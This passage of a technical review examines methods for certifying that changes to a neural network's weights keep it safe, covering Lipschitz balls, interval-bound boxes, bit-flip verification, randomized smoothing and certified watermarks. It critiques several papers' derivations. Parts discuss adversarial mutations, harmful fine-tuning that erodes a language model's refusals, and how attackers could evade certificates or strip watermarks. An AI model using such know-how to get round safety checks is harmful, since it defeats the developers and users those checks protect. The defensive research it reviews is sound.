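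3. With w = 0.2, which is inside the radius, the position reaches exp(0.8), or about 2.23, so the system is unsafe.

Bounding the sensitivity for every w up to R gives L = 4 × exp(4R), and the valid radius is 0.142.

Sensitivity along the original trajectory therefore doesn't bound every model in the ball. Scrivens calls the absence of false acceptances "unconditional" for controllers with up to 17,408 weights, but the published derivation doesn't establish this. The radius of 0.0021 used as the lower end of the robot's bracket is provisional for the same reason.

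The repair may be small, because the slope has little room to change in a tiny ball. In the three-weight model, the steepest slope is 20% above the central slope within a radius of 0.341, but less than 0.002% above it within a radius of 0.00003. A proof would still need a limit on how fast the slope can change. In the robot's case, the slope can change suddenly because the simulator limits the force to 5 units. When the controller's output exceeds that limit, a small change in the output has no effect, but a nearby controller's output may fall below the limit, where every change affects the force.

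Scrivens reports the same analytical L, 45.7, for all four of the simpler feedforward controllers, which have between 130 and 4,610 weights. A value calculated along each controller's own trajectory should vary, as the sampled values do. Two of the sampled values, 60.0 and 63.7, also exceed the analytical value, which is meant to be an upper bound. This is consistent if the sampled values include the usual safety factor of 2.5, because the observed slopes were then only about 24 and 25. Otherwise, the analytical value is not a valid upper bound.

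### The radius shrinks as controllers grow

Scrivens compared sampled constants with trajectory-based ones for controllers of seven sizes.

| Weights | Sampled L | Analytical L | Radius from sampled L | Radius from analytical L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 84 | 7.64 | 53.6 | 0.0629 | 0.0090 |
| 240 | 11.16 | 141.1 | 0.0262 | 0.0021 |
| 768 | 9.32 | 560.3 | 0.0511 | 0.00085 |
| 2,688 | 9.12 | 1,849 | 0.0346 | 0.00017 |
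| 5,760 | 7.19 | 2,223 | 0.0529 | 0.00017 |
| 9,984 | 6.04 | 4,221 | 0.0562 | 0.00008 |
| 17,408 | 8.50 | 6,533 | 0.0238 | 0.00003 |

The sampled constant shows no clear trend, while the analytical one grows more than a hundredfold. For the largest controller, the two constants differ by a factor of 769.

The true constant probably lies between the two estimates. For a linear function with 17,408 weights, the largest of 200 random probes, multiplied by 2.5, would still be about 18 times too small. That leaves a factor of about 43, much of which may be slack in the analytical calculation. That much slack would easily cover a slight increase in slope within the ball, so the analytical radius may well be safe even though its derivation is incomplete.

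### The missing product in the transformer bound

Scrivens also derived a bound for transformers, the type of network behind most language models. A mutation in layer k alters that layer's output, and each later layer may enlarge the alteration. The final output therefore changes by at most

Σₖ Lₖ × ‖Δₖ‖ × Pₖ.

In its formal statement of the result, Scrivens accepts a mutation if Σₖ Lₖ‖Δₖ‖ ≤ m, where Δₖ is the change to the adapter weights in layer k and Lₖ is the layer's sensitivity to that change. This condition omits Pₖ, the product of the later layers' Lipschitz constants, which the full derivation includes.

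The shorter check would be safe if every Pₖ were at most 1. But a transformer layer adds its result to its input, so the standard bound on each layer is 1 plus a positive amount. In a model with 28 layers, a factor of 1.1 per layer makes P₁ about 13, and a factor of 2 makes it about 134 million.

The formula for Lₖ has a similar omission. One line of the derivation includes the size of the adapter matrices, the size of the attention layer's key weights and the squared length of the normalised input, but the next line drops all three without explanation. In GPT-2, the squared length alone is about 768 if the normalisation's scale factors are close to 1.

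Scrivens used the shorter check to estimate how many training steps fit in the ball. The estimates range from 11.6 for a two-layer toy model to 2.3 for a model with the dimensions of Qwen-7B, and Scrivens concludes that the bound is useful at every size. These estimates match a calculation that divides a margin of 0.3 equally among the layers and omits Pₖ. If each later layer enlarged a change by only 10%, the estimate of 2.3 steps would fall to about half a step.

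The calculation also assumes very short steps, in which each layer's weights move a total distance of 0.00005, the learning rate in Scrivens's Qwen experiment. With AdamW, the optimiser used there, the learning rate is roughly the distance each individual weight moves. Every layer had about 45,000 adapter weights, so a whole layer can move much farther in one step. The 200 steps moved the weights by 2.583 in total, so the average step was at least 0.013.

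With Lₖ = 94, the value for Qwen-7B, a step of that size brings the sum in the check to at least 1.2, however the change is divided among the layers. This is four times the assumed margin, even without Pₖ. So the claim that 2 to 12 training steps fit in the ball is unsupported, and even one average step from the actual Qwen run would not fit.

Scrivens argues that a finite constant exists for large language models, but acknowledges that calculating a usable one is an open problem. A finite constant can be far too large to use. Newhouse (2025), in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, trained transformers while limiting their sensitivity to input changes, which Pₖ measures for the later layers. A 145-million-parameter model with a bound below 10 reached 21% accuracy on internet text, but matching an ordinary model's 39.4% required a bound of 10²⁶⁴. The model's true sensitivity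 may be far lower, but a certificate can use only the proven bound.

Designing the network around the certificate may work better. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) reviews a decade of work on layers with built-in Lipschitz bounds. The layers' guarantees cover changes to inputs, but such layers would also help with changes to weights. If no later layer can enlarge a change, every Pₖ is at most 1 and the bound still holds without it. Newhouse's results suggest that a strict Lipschitz limit currently makes a transformer much less accurate.

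### How many mutations the gate accepts

A smaller radius also makes the gate less useful, because it rejects more safe mutations. If a mutation adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each of d weights, Scrivens gives the chance of acceptance as

P(χ²_d < r²/σ²).

The symbol χ²_d stands for the sum of d squared standard normal variables, which is the squared size of the mutation divided by σ². This sum averages d, so the gate accepts about half of all mutations when σ = r/√d. With many weights, the acceptance rate falls abruptly around that point. These are the rates for the robot's 240 weights and radius of 0.0073:

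| Noise per weight, σ | Share of mutations accepted |
|---|---|
| 0.00033 | almost 100% |
| 0.0004 | 99.99% |
| 0.00047 | about half |
| 0.0005 | 11% |
| 0.0006 | about one in a million |
| 0.01 | about one in 10²⁶⁸ |

Scrivens says in an appendix that σ = 0.00033 gives about 50% acceptance. The formula gives almost 100%, which agrees with the experiment, where the gate accepted all 500 proposals.

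At the original mutation scale of 0.01, the ball gate rejects every mutation, even though about 19% are safe. Two other gates in Scrivens's comparison ran the full safety test and accepted some safe mutations and no unsafe ones at that scale, but they took much longer. The ball gate achieves its speed and 100% acceptance rate only when the mutations are about 30 times smaller.

Scrivens reports that the noise level σ has to fall roughly in proportion to d^−0.54 as the number of weights d grows, based on the sampled radii. The same fit to the analytical radii gives about d^−1.5. For 17,408 weights, σ would have to be about 0.0000002 for the gate to accept half of the mutations using the analytical radius, compared with 0.00018 using the sampled radius.

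An optimiser can shorten its steps to fit inside any ball, so the acceptance formula doesn't limit it in the same way. The ball still limits how far it can move. Over short distances, the possible improvement is roughly proportional to the radius. For the largest controller, replacing the sampled radius with the analytical one would therefore reduce the possible improvement within one ball by a factor of nearly 800.

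## Certify a region with interval arithmetic

Interval bound propagation computes a lower and an upper limit for every unit, whereas a Lipschitz bound summarizes the whole network in one number. Each weight can therefore have its own permitted range, which makes the certified region a box rather than a ball. The gate accepts a mutation if every weight stays inside its range.

The calculation takes one fixed input and works forward through the network:

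1. Give each weight a range, such as its current value plus or minus 0.01.
2. For each unit, find the smallest and largest sums that the weights and incoming values could produce. The product of two ranges lies between the smallest and largest of the four products of their endpoints.
3. Apply the activation function to both limits. This works for any function that never decreases, such as ReLU. GELU dips slightly before it rises, so it needs separate treatment.
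4. At the output, combine the limits in the most harmful way. For a classifier, this means the lowest score for the correct label and the highest score for each rival. If the correct label still wins, every model in the box classifies that input correctly.

Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Safe Model Updates*, put the cost at no more than four ordinary runs of the network.

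### The three-weight model

The model f = w₁(w₂ − w₃) describes a small network with an input of 1. The hidden unit is w₁, the two outputs are w₁w₂ and w₁w₃, and f is the first output minus the second. The verified weights are (1, 3, 1), and the model is unsafe if f reaches 3. Each weight may move by up to a, where a < 1.

1. The hidden unit lies between 1 − a and 1 + a.
2. The first output is at most (1 + a)(3 + a) = 3 + 4a + a².
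3. The second output is at least (1 − a)(1 − a) = 1 − 2a + a².
4. The gap is therefore at most 2 + 6a, which stays below 3 if a is less than 1/6, or about 0.167.

The true limit on a is larger, because step 2 sets w₁ to 1 + a while step 3 sets it to 1 − a, and w₁ can't have both values in a single model. The worst real model has f = (1 + a)(2 + 2a), which reaches 3 when a is about 0.225. For a = 0.2, the interval bound is 3.2, but the true maximum of f is 2.88.

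Subtracting w₃ from w₂ before multiplying by w₁ would give the exact answer here. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues bound each output separately, so their bounds are as loose as those from the longer calculation. They also use a faster formula for multiplying matrices of ranges, which makes the bounds slightly looser and would certify only ±0.158.

A box of ±a contains the Euclidean ball of radius a, so certifying the box also certifies the ball. The box's corners extend much farther out than the ball.

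### Search for a large safe box

Checking a given box is easy, but someone still has to choose its ranges. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues call the target a locally invariant domain: a connected region T that contains the current weights, in which every model meets a stated requirement on average over the task's data. If φ measures failure on one example, the condition is

average of φ(θ′, x, y) ≤ δ for every θ′ in T.

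In their experiments, φ is one minus accuracy. The current model alone satisfies the definition if it meets the requirement, but a region containing one model permits no updates. They therefore search for a large box, using the expression

size(T) + λ × (δ − B(T)),

where B(T) is the average interval bound on failure and λ is the price of exceeding δ. The search alternates between two steps. One adjusts the ranges to increase the expression, and the other raises λ if the bound exceeds δ or lowers it if there is room to spare. The paper's printed update formulas have both signs reversed for this expression, so anyone implementing them should check the directions.

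Accuracy changes in jumps, like a pass rate, so the search uses the model's probability for the correct label. Once the search stops, the method recalculates the bound for the finished box using accuracy itself instead of this probability. A poor search can therefore produce a small or useless box, but an unsafe box cannot pass this final certification.

The boxes grew as the search continued, but the most useful ones for learning the next task appeared early. The search tended to widen the ranges of weights that hardly affected the output while keeping the important weights almost fixed. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues therefore save several boxes during the search and choose among them in the next round of training.

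### Approve updates before anyone proposes them

To enforce the certificate, the developer moves any weight outside its range to the nearest limit. For example, if the range is 0.95 to 1.05 and an optimiser update would set the weight to 1.20, the developer sets it to 1.05. This projection may undo the update's improvement, but it keeps the model inside the certified box.

As with the ball rule, the proof depends only on where the weights end up, so the guarantee also covers adversarial mutations. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues' definition explicitly requires safety for every possible new dataset, including one that an adversary has chosen.

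The gate has to run after the last change, and everything without a certified range has to stay fixed. Batch normalisation is easy to miss because it rescales values using running averages, which may change during later training even if the weights don't. Developers have to freeze those averages or include them in the proof.

Regulators have a practical interest in this kind of approval. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues cite 2023 guiding principles from the US Food and Drug Administration and its Canadian and British counterparts on planned changes to medical devices that use machine learning. They say the US approach allows pre-planned updates if the developer can show in advance that the updates are safe. A certified box could supply part of that evidence, though they present this as a future application.

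### The InterContiNet experiments

Researchers first developed these boxes to prevent forgetting, in which a network loses an old skill while learning a new one. *Continual Learning with Guarantees via Weight Interval Constraints* (Wołczyk, Piczak and colleagues, 2022) introduced a method called InterContiNet, which starts with wide weight ranges and shrinks them until the network gets enough training examples right even in the worst case. The weights for each new task must then lie inside the previous box.

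The experiments use standard image datasets split into five tasks with two classes each, and the network trains on one task at a time. In the easiest setting, the network knows which task an image comes from. In the middle setting, it doesn't know the task but only has to choose between the same two labels in every task. In the hardest setting, it must tell all ten classes apart.

The table gives average accuracy over all five tasks at the end of training. EWC penalises changes to weights that mattered for earlier tasks, and LwF trains the network to keep reproducing its old outputs, but neither provides a guarantee.

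| Dataset and setting | InterContiNet | EWC | LwF | Ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, task known | 98.9% | 97.0% | 97.0% | 96.3% |
| Handwritten digits, two labels | 77.8% | 76.9% | 82.8% | 64.6% |
| Handwritten digits, ten labels | 40.7% | 18.9% | 49.4% | 19.0% |
| Colour photos, task known | 72.6% | 67.3% | 93.0% | 64.7% |
| Colour photos, two labels | 69.5% | 70.3% | 77.0% | 69.2% |
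| Colour photos, ten labels | 19.1% | 11.8% | 13.9% | 15.6% |

The ranges applied to the whole network except the separate output layers used when the task was known. The method with the guarantee lost little accuracy compared with EWC, but LwF was more accurate in four of the six rows. Every method did poorly in the last row, where even training on all the tasks at once reached only 82.7%.

Certified accuracy is lower than actual accuracy. On a dataset of clothing images, the network reached 95.3% accuracy on its first task. With the strictest setting tested, InterContiNet guaranteed that accuracy on this task would not fall below about 90.5%. With the loosest setting, it guaranteed only about 5%, though actual accuracy stayed above 90%. These guarantees apply to the training images, so they don't directly limit errors on new ones.

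An inequality in the paper's main theorem is reversed. It places the worst loss in a later, smaller box at or above the worst loss in the earlier box that contains it, but the smaller box's worst loss can only be equal or lower. The guarantee still holds because a bound for the earlier box also covers every box inside it.

### The locally invariant domain experiments

Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues repeated the digit test with a network of two small convolutional layers and one dense layer, all trainable. They randomly paired an odd and an even digit in each task and averaged the results over 100 runs. Every method did well when the network was given the task identity. In the two harder settings, their method was competitive with EWC and LwF and also provided a guarantee. InterContiNet's ranges often collapsed in these tests, leaving little room to learn.

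For the colour photos, they trained ResNet18 on the first task and then updated only the end of the network. The main text describes this part as the final linear layer, but the appendix describes a small multi-layer classifier. The two also differ on whether the classes were paired randomly or by hand. With two fixed labels, the method's actual accuracy was consistently higher than the baselines', but its certified accuracy was lower than what the baselines achieved. The paper plots the certified accuracies but does not tabulate them.

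The language-model experiments changed even less of the model, training only one linear layer to detect hate speech from the outputs of frozen embedding models by OpenAI, Voyage and other developers. They certified a box for that layer on one dataset, then updated the layer on each of five others. The updates sometimes matched or beat a baseline that used EWC with one of the embedding models, and the guarantees on the original dataset were often substantial. A similar test started with English sentiment analysis and moved to other languages.

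Intervals give exact limits for each example in a single linear layer, because the layer's inputs are fixed and each output has its own weights. The results therefore show that developers can certify updates to a classifier built on a language model. They are weak evidence about boxes for the language model's own weights, which never changed.

A valid box can also leave the network too little room to learn a new task. In one version of the digit test with ten labels, an ordinary box let the network reach only 20% accuracy on its second task. Freezing the 5% of weights that mattered most for the first task raised this to 39%. When a small sample of the second task was available in advance, freezing the 82.5% of weights that mattered least for that task raised accuracy to 73%. The guarantee didn't depend on this sample. Results varied widely between runs, with standard deviations of 15 to 25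 percentage points.

Training on two digit tasks took 43 seconds with the new method, 70 with InterContiNet and 16 with ordinary training. The search for the box took 13 of the 43 seconds.

### Extend the result from test examples to new data

The interval calculation gives a guarantee only for the specific examples used in it. A claim about all future data from the same source must also account for the chance that those examples are unrepresentative, and an adversary makes this harder.

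Suppose a box contains 1,000 models, each of which fails on a random 10% of cases, independently of the others. A given model passes all of 50 test cases with probability 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%, so around five will have perfect scores. An attacker who has seen the test can choose one of these. That model's average test score is almost useless for estimating how often it fails on new cases.

The safer procedure is to test the whole box:

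1. Fix the box before drawing the test data.
2. Draw N fresh examples.
3. Count an example as a failure if the interval bound leaves open that any model in the box fails on it.
4. Add √(ln(1/β)/(2N)) to the failure rate, where β is the accepted chance of error.

With probability at least 1 − β, the result is an upper limit on the true failure rate of every model in the box. This limit holds even if the attacker chooses the update after seeing the test data, because the count in step 3 doesn't depend on that choice. In the example with 1,000 models, almost every case has at least one model that fails on it, so the count would be close to 50 out of 50.

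This protection can be too cautious. If one model fails only on the first of two examples and another fails only on the second, step 3 counts two failures, even though each model fails on only one.

Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues include the correction in step 4, but their formula applies it to the average score of a single updated model. This is valid if the update was chosen without knowledge of the test data, but not if it is adversarial. Their certificate for the box already averages each example's worst case, so applying the correction to that average would fix the problem.

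The data must also be fresh. The text specifies a held-out set, but the printed algorithm uses the same data to train the model and shape the box. The search widens the box until those examples barely meet the requirement, so new examples may do worse.

The correction at 95% confidence is 2.7 percentage points with 2,000 fresh images, roughly the number the standard digit test set provides for each pair. It rises to 3.6 points if the developer saves ten boxes and wants all ten guarantees to hold simultaneously. With 200 images, the correction for a single box is 8.7 points.

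Some developers may not need to certify a whole region. *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback* (2026) certifies a candidate model after its weights are frozen. A plain average over fresh test data is then enough, but each new candidate needs another evaluation.

### Avoid sampling by listing every case

*SafeAdapt* (Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker, 2026) removed the sampling step by using environments small enough to list completely. In one, an agent must cross a frozen lake without falling into holes in the ice. The paper listed every position from which some move could lead into a hole and certified a box of weights in which the agent always prefers a safe move.

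The test adds up the probabilities of the safe moves. If three of four moves are safe, their total must exceed 3/4 to pass. At least one safe move then has a probability above 1/4, while the unsafe move has less than 1/4, so the agent's most likely move is safe. This guarantee assumes the agent always takes that move.

All layers of the agent's network could change as it learned a new lake with holes in different places. The table shows the results on a four-by-four grid.

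| Method | Safe choices at risky positions, old lake | Safe journeys, old lake | Success on new lake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted training | 88% | 10% | 100% |
| EWC | 94% | 60% | 100% |
| SafeAdapt | 100% | 100% | 100% |

On an eight-by-eight grid, SafeAdapt remained perfectly safe on the old lake, but its success on the new one fell to 88%, compared with 100% for the other methods. The agent could see which lake it was on, which made it easier to keep the two behaviours separate. SafeAdapt also kept every risky choice safe in a second environment without that cue. A complete list makes the result deterministic, but compiling one would be impractical for the free-form prompts a language model receives.

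### Why early layers end up nearly frozen

Intervals lose information at every layer because they record each unit's limits but not how the units vary together. Krukowski, Wilczak and colleagues (2024), in *Make Interval Bound Propagation great again*, call this the wrapping effect and show that it occurs even in networks without nonlinear activations.

The error can grow quickly. If a layer rotates a square by 45 degrees, the square's size doesn't change, but the smallest upright box around it is √2 times as wide. The next layer starts from that larger box and may widen it again. After ten such layers, the box is 32 times as wide as the original square.

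Interval bounds can be too loose to prove robustness even for a two-layer network. *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (2023) gives a small example in which a maximum below zero proves that the network is robust to changed inputs. The true maximum is −0.3, but the interval bound is 0.6, so the proof fails.

Changes to early weights pass through more layers, which makes their bounds looser. Suppose each unit receives 100 inputs through weights of 0.1 or −0.1. The absolute values add up to 10, so an interval can become ten times as wide at each layer. After three such layers, the bound on a change can be 1,000 times as wide as the bound on a similar change at the end. A search for a large box therefore gives the early weights very narrow ranges. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues warn that early layers can become effectively frozen in deep networks.

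An interval method would tend to restrict the early layers whether or not their weights are more dangerous. *Understanding Fault Tolerance of Adversarially Robust Pruned Models* (2026) cites earlier evidence that the lower layers of convolutional networks are more fragile, but Evans and Tanner found the opposite pattern in the language model Phi-2.

Tighter methods keep some of the relationships between values that interval arithmetic discards. *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* (Sosnin, Müller et al., 2024) extends CROWN, which bounds each unit with linear functions of earlier units, to networks with uncertain weights. If a weight's range includes both positive and negative values, the choice of linear bound is ambiguous, so the method uses plain upper and lower limits for that unit. The method therefore helps less when weight ranges are wide.

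Another option is to restrict only the weights that seem to matter for safety. *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?* (2026) tested four methods of locating such weights in language models and found that different datasets led to very different selections. Freezing one selection may still help, but it doesn't prove that the model stays safe when the other weights change.

### Bit flips in quantized networks

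Quantized networks store each weight as a small integer, so hardware faults and attacks can change it to only a finite list of new values. Some of these changes are large enough that they could easily take the model outside a small certified ball. For example, flipping the sign bit of an 8-bit weight turns 85 into −43.

Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Verification of Bit-Flip Attacks against Quantized Neural Networks*, built a tool called BFAVerifier for an attacker who can flip a few bits in any one weight or bias. It works in two stages:

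1. For each parameter, find a range that contains every value the attacker could produce. Split it into positive and negative parts, then bound the output with linear functions. If the proof fails, divide the range again.
2. Give any parameters that remain unproven to an exact solver, which considers their possible values one by one using on/off variables.

For ReLU networks, the method is sound and complete. Given enough time, it either proves that no such attack works or finds one. It also allows the input to vary within a chosen region, so a single proof covers a corrupted weight and a changed input together. Separate certificates cannot cover this combination.

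Zhang and colleagues tested networks for reading digits and for avoiding aircraft collisions, with up to 5,120 hidden units. They proved most of the ordinary networks in their benchmark safe from these attacks. The first stage was up to 30 times faster than checking each possible attack separately. If it can't prove every parameter safe, it lists those that may be vulnerable, so engineers can limit memory protection to those parameters.

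The restriction to one parameter greatly reduces the number of possible changes. The smallest digit network had about 8,280 parameters of 8 bits each, so about 66,000 single-bit flips are possible. Allowing one flip in each of two parameters gives about 2.2 billion combinations. Zhang and colleagues argue that flipping several chosen bits is difficult in practice, but they exclude attackers who can write directly to memory. Their threat model also excludes training steps, which can change every weight.

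### Why exact checks are hard

Wurm (2026), in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, proved that exact verification becomes much harder when many weights can vary continuously. With fixed weights, a ReLU network is linear once we know which units are active, so solvers can combine linear equations with yes-or-no choices about which units are active. When the weights vary too, the equations multiply variable weights by variable inputs to each layer, which makes them polynomial.

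Wurm showed that deciding whether a box of weights contains a harmful model is as hard as deciding whether a general system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution. This makes the problem ∃ℝ-complete, so it is at least as hard as NP-complete problems and probably harder. The result holds even for networks without nonlinear activations if some weights appear in two places, as they do in convolutional layers. It also holds for very narrow boxes, so tightening the ranges doesn't remove the difficulty in the worst case.

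Unless these problems are much easier than computer scientists expect, any fast method that is sound for every box must reject some safe ones, which is why developers accept loose interval bounds. Some networks may still be easy to check exactly, as the three-weight model is. Wurm leaves open how hard the problem is when only one weight varies or when no weight appears twice.

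## Turn random noise into a worst-case guarantee

Lipschitz and interval bounds track a change through a network layer by layer and become looser at each one. Randomized smoothing avoids this tracking by changing the system itself, which now adds fresh Gaussian noise to its weights before each answer. The guarantee covers the average result over that noise. This average can't fall quickly as the weights change in any direction, even when a small mutation would ruin the noiseless model.

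*Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) proved the standard bound for noise added to images. *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (Rosenfeld, Winston and colleagues, 2020) pointed out that the theory works for any yes-or-no function, and used it to certify classifiers against changed training labels. Chen and colleagues applied the theory to the weights of language models.

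Let h(θ) be a safety score between 0 and 1, such as the share of harmful requests a model refuses. The smoothed score p(θ) is the average of h(θ + ε), where ε adds independent noise with standard deviation σ to every weight. After any mutation Δ of size s,

p(θ + Δ) ≥ Φ(Φ⁻¹(p(θ)) − s/σ).

Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z, and Φ⁻¹ reverses it. For example, 90% of the distribution lies below 1.28, so Φ⁻¹(0.9) = 1.28. The formula turns the score into a number of standard deviations, subtracts the size of the mutation in the same units, and turns the result back into a score.

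### Why the average can't fall quickly

Cohen and colleagues prove the bound by constructing the worst possible case:

1. Picture the noisy copies of the verified model as a cloud centred on θ. After the mutation, the cloud has the same shape, but its centre is a distance s away.
2. Suppose a share p of the first cloud is safe. An adversary who could design the safe region would put it where the first cloud is dense compared with the second. It would then cover as little of the second cloud as possible.
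3. The ratio of the two densities depends only on how far a point lies in the direction of Δ. The worst safe region is therefore everything on the near side of a flat wall perpendicular to Δ.
4. In that direction, the cloud is a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. For a share p to lie on the near side, the wall must be σΦ⁻¹(p) from θ.
5. The wall is only σΦ⁻¹(p) − s from the new centre, so the share on the near side is now Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − s/σ). Any other safe region keeps at least this much.

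The same argument covers scores between 0 and 1, because a score of 0.7 can count as a 70% chance of passing. Neither the architecture nor the number of weights appears in the formula. The bound is the best possible given only p and σ, because the flat wall reaches it exactly.

Smoothing also solves the problem that a pass rate has no useful Lipschitz constant. The pass rate's average over the noise has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1/(√(2π)σ), or about 133 when σ = 0.003.

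The guarantee covers the share of noisy copies that stay safe, but the mutated model can still fail without noise. Take the three-weight model f = w₁(w₂ − w₃) with weights (1, 3, 1), where a copy is safe if f stays below 3. If the system adds noise with σ = 0.2 to the weights, about 97% of the copies are safe. The smallest harmful mutation has a size of 0.370, and the formula guarantees that at least 52% of the copies are still safe after it. The true share is also about 52%, because the boundary of the safe region is nearly flat. Without noise, the mutated model reaches f = 3 and fails.

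### How smoothing differs from random testing

A random test of an ordinary model and a smoothing certificate can use the same count of noisy copies that passed, but the systems then run different weights. The ordinary system runs θ + Δ without added noise, so an optimiser can choose a harmful Δ that random draws would almost never hit. A smoothed system adds noise that the optimiser can't predict when choosing Δ. A small pocket of unsafe weights then does little harm, because the noise moves almost every copy out of it.

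This protection requires the system to add the noise after the last mutation. The certificate doesn't cover an attacker who turns the noise off, chooses the random numbers, or steals the weights and runs them without noise.

Nobody can calculate p exactly for a large network, so developers estimate it by sampling and use a lower confidence limit. The guarantee therefore comes with a confidence level, such as 99%. The uncertainty comes only from estimating the average at θ. If the limit is correct there, the bound holds for every mutation, so trying many mutations doesn't improve an attacker's chances of finding an exception.

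The number of samples limits the radius. Suppose every sampled copy passes and the developer wants 99.9% confidence. With 1,000 samples, the smoothed score provably stays above one half for mutations up to about 2.5σ. The radius grows to 3.8σ with 100,000 samples and 4.8σ with 10 million.

### How little distance a wide basin buys

Chen and colleagues estimated a smoothed safety score of at least 0.9 for Qwen2.5-7B at σ = 0.003, using the harmful requests in the AdvBench benchmark. The table shows the results of applying their theorem to this score and two higher ones.

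| Size of mutation | Guarantee if p = 0.9 | If p = 0.99 | If p = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.83 | 0.98 | 0.997 |
| 0.003 | 0.61 | 0.91 | 0.98 |
| 0.006 | 0.24 | 0.63 | 0.86 |
| 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.16 | 0.40 |
| 0.071 | almost 0 | almost 0 | almost 0 |

With 7.6 billion weights, the noise has a typical length of 0.003 × √7,600,000,000, or about 260. (Chen and colleagues give 251, which corresponds to 7 billion weights.) The model keeps an average score of 0.9 under noise of this length, yet the guarantee falls to 0.61 for a mutation about 87,000 times shorter. The noise spreads over billions of directions and typically moves the weights only about 0.003 along any one of them. A good average therefore rules out a large unsafe region very close to θ in any direction, but is weak evidence about what lies further out.

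A mutation of size 0.0038 lowers the guarantee to one half. Many language models store their weights in bfloat16, a 16-bit format in which values near 0.01 are about 0.00006 apart. In a model with 7.6 billion weights, moving 4,000 weights near 0.01 by one step each produces a mutation of that size.

The last row is the size of the parameter change in Chen and colleagues' fine-tuning run on harmful data, 0.071 or about 24σ. Even if all 100,000 sampled answers were safe, the guaranteed probability of a safe answer would fall to one half at a change of only 0.011. Keeping it above one half up to 0.071 at this noise level would take more than 10^120 samples.

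Their appendix lists a "guaranteed region" of 0.01, and every fine-tuned model they measured lies outside it. At that distance, a smoothed score of 0.9 guarantees a score of only 0.02, and guaranteeing 0.5 would require a smoothed score of about 0.9996. Chen and colleagues explain that the guarantee is for the worst direction, so ordinary fine-tuning can usually go much further without damage. That is reasonable, but the guarantee doesn't cover the harmful run either.

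One passage in the appendix gives the noise level as 0.03 instead of 0.003, which would make every distance ten times larger. The smaller value matches the main text and the table of distances.

Chen and colleagues also apply the theorem to changed prompts. Replacing one token with another has the same effect on the first layer as changing that layer's weights, so a small enough replacement falls within the bound. This works for near-identical tokens, such as "hi" with and without a leading space, but most replacements are too large. They present the argument as a heuristic because it covers only the first layer.

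### What an average score means for safety

With a guarantee of 0.61, the system could still give harmful answers to up to 39% of the benchmark's harmful requests, averaged over the noise, and few developers would call that safe. A useful safety claim needs a smoothed score very close to 1 before any mutation, and the allowed mutations must be very small.

The average also doesn't show how the failures are distributed. An average refusal rate of 61% could mean that every noisy copy refuses 61% of the requests, or that 61% of the copies refuse everything and the others refuse nothing. If the system draws new noise for each answer, both cases give the same long-run failure rate. But a developer who draws the noise once and keeps that copy may get one that refuses nothing.

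Chen and colleagues' theorem for a single draw relies on the Lipschitz constant of the original score. A pass rate doesn't have one, so the theorem gives no guarantee here. They also report that one draw performs about as well as many in practice, which is useful evidence but not a proof.

A majority vote among noisy copies of a classifier can be more accurate than the average copy. If more than half of the copies label an input correctly, a vote among enough of them will almost certainly return the correct label. Free-form answers are harder to combine, so *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) labels each response as harmful or harmless, then certifies that label against changes to an image. The same approach could work for changed weights, but developers would have to certify each prompt separately, because most copies can fail on some prompts even when the benchmark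 average is good.

### Watermarks that survive weight changes

*Certified Neural Network Watermarks with Randomized Smoothing* (Bansal, Chiang and colleagues, 2022) had already used weight smoothing to prove ownership of a network. The owner trains the network to give chosen, meaningless labels to a secret set of images. Another network that gives the same labels probably came from the owner's, so a thief may try to change the weights until the network stops giving them.

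The certificate gives a lower bound on the median accuracy of many noisy copies on the secret images. After a mutation of size s, this median is at least the Φ(−s/σ) percentile of the original copies' accuracies. When s = σ, this is the 16th percentile. So if 84% of the original copies label at least half of the secret images as intended, the median stays at one half or more after any mutation of size σ or less.

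Bansal and colleagues drew 10,000 noisy copies for each certificate. The table shows the accuracy they could guarantee on secret images with text printed over them.

| Dataset and noise | s = 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, σ = 1 | 95% | 47% | 3% | 0% | 0% |
| Colour photos, σ = 1 | 100% | 100% | 93% | 51% | 5% |
| Colour photos, σ = 1.2 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 98% | 74% |

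Raising σ from 1 to 1.2 nearly doubled the guarantee at a distance of 1. But accuracy on ordinary photos fell from 89.3% without this training to 86.0% at σ = 1 and 84.2% at σ = 1.2.

Bansal and colleagues argue that certifying a distance above 1.8 would be meaningless, because a gradient search within that distance reduced the network's accuracy to 8.4%, about the level of guessing. But that search looked for the most harmful mutation. Many others of that size or larger leave a network useful, and a thief would choose one of those. One pass through the data with ordinary fine-tuning moved the photo network's weights by 2.85 at a low learning rate and 19.9 at a higher one. Even at the low rate, the weights left the certified ball after about a third of the pass.

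The watermark often lasted well beyond its guarantee. After 50 passes at the lower learning rate, the median accuracy of the noisy copies on the secret images was still 100%, while the same weights without noise scored 9.4%. But a stronger attack, which retrained the network on its own outputs with an added penalty on its weights, removed the smoothed watermark completely.

The difference between 100% and 9.4% matters less for a watermark than for safety, because the person checking ownership has the suspect's weights and can add the noise. Users of an AI system are protected only if the developer runs the noisy version.

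### An extension to image generators

In *Cert-LAS*, Qi, Li and colleagues (2026) extended certified watermarks to Stable Diffusion v1.4, a text-to-image model. They trained it to produce normal-looking pictures of cats and dogs that a private classifier mislabels. To check a suspect model, they add noise to its weights and test whether the classifier mislabels its pictures significantly more often than those from an unmarked model.

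They first measured how weight changes affected an existing watermark, SleeperMark. A random change had to reach a magnitude of 0.009 to weaken it noticeably, but an adversarial change of 0.0003 did significant damage.

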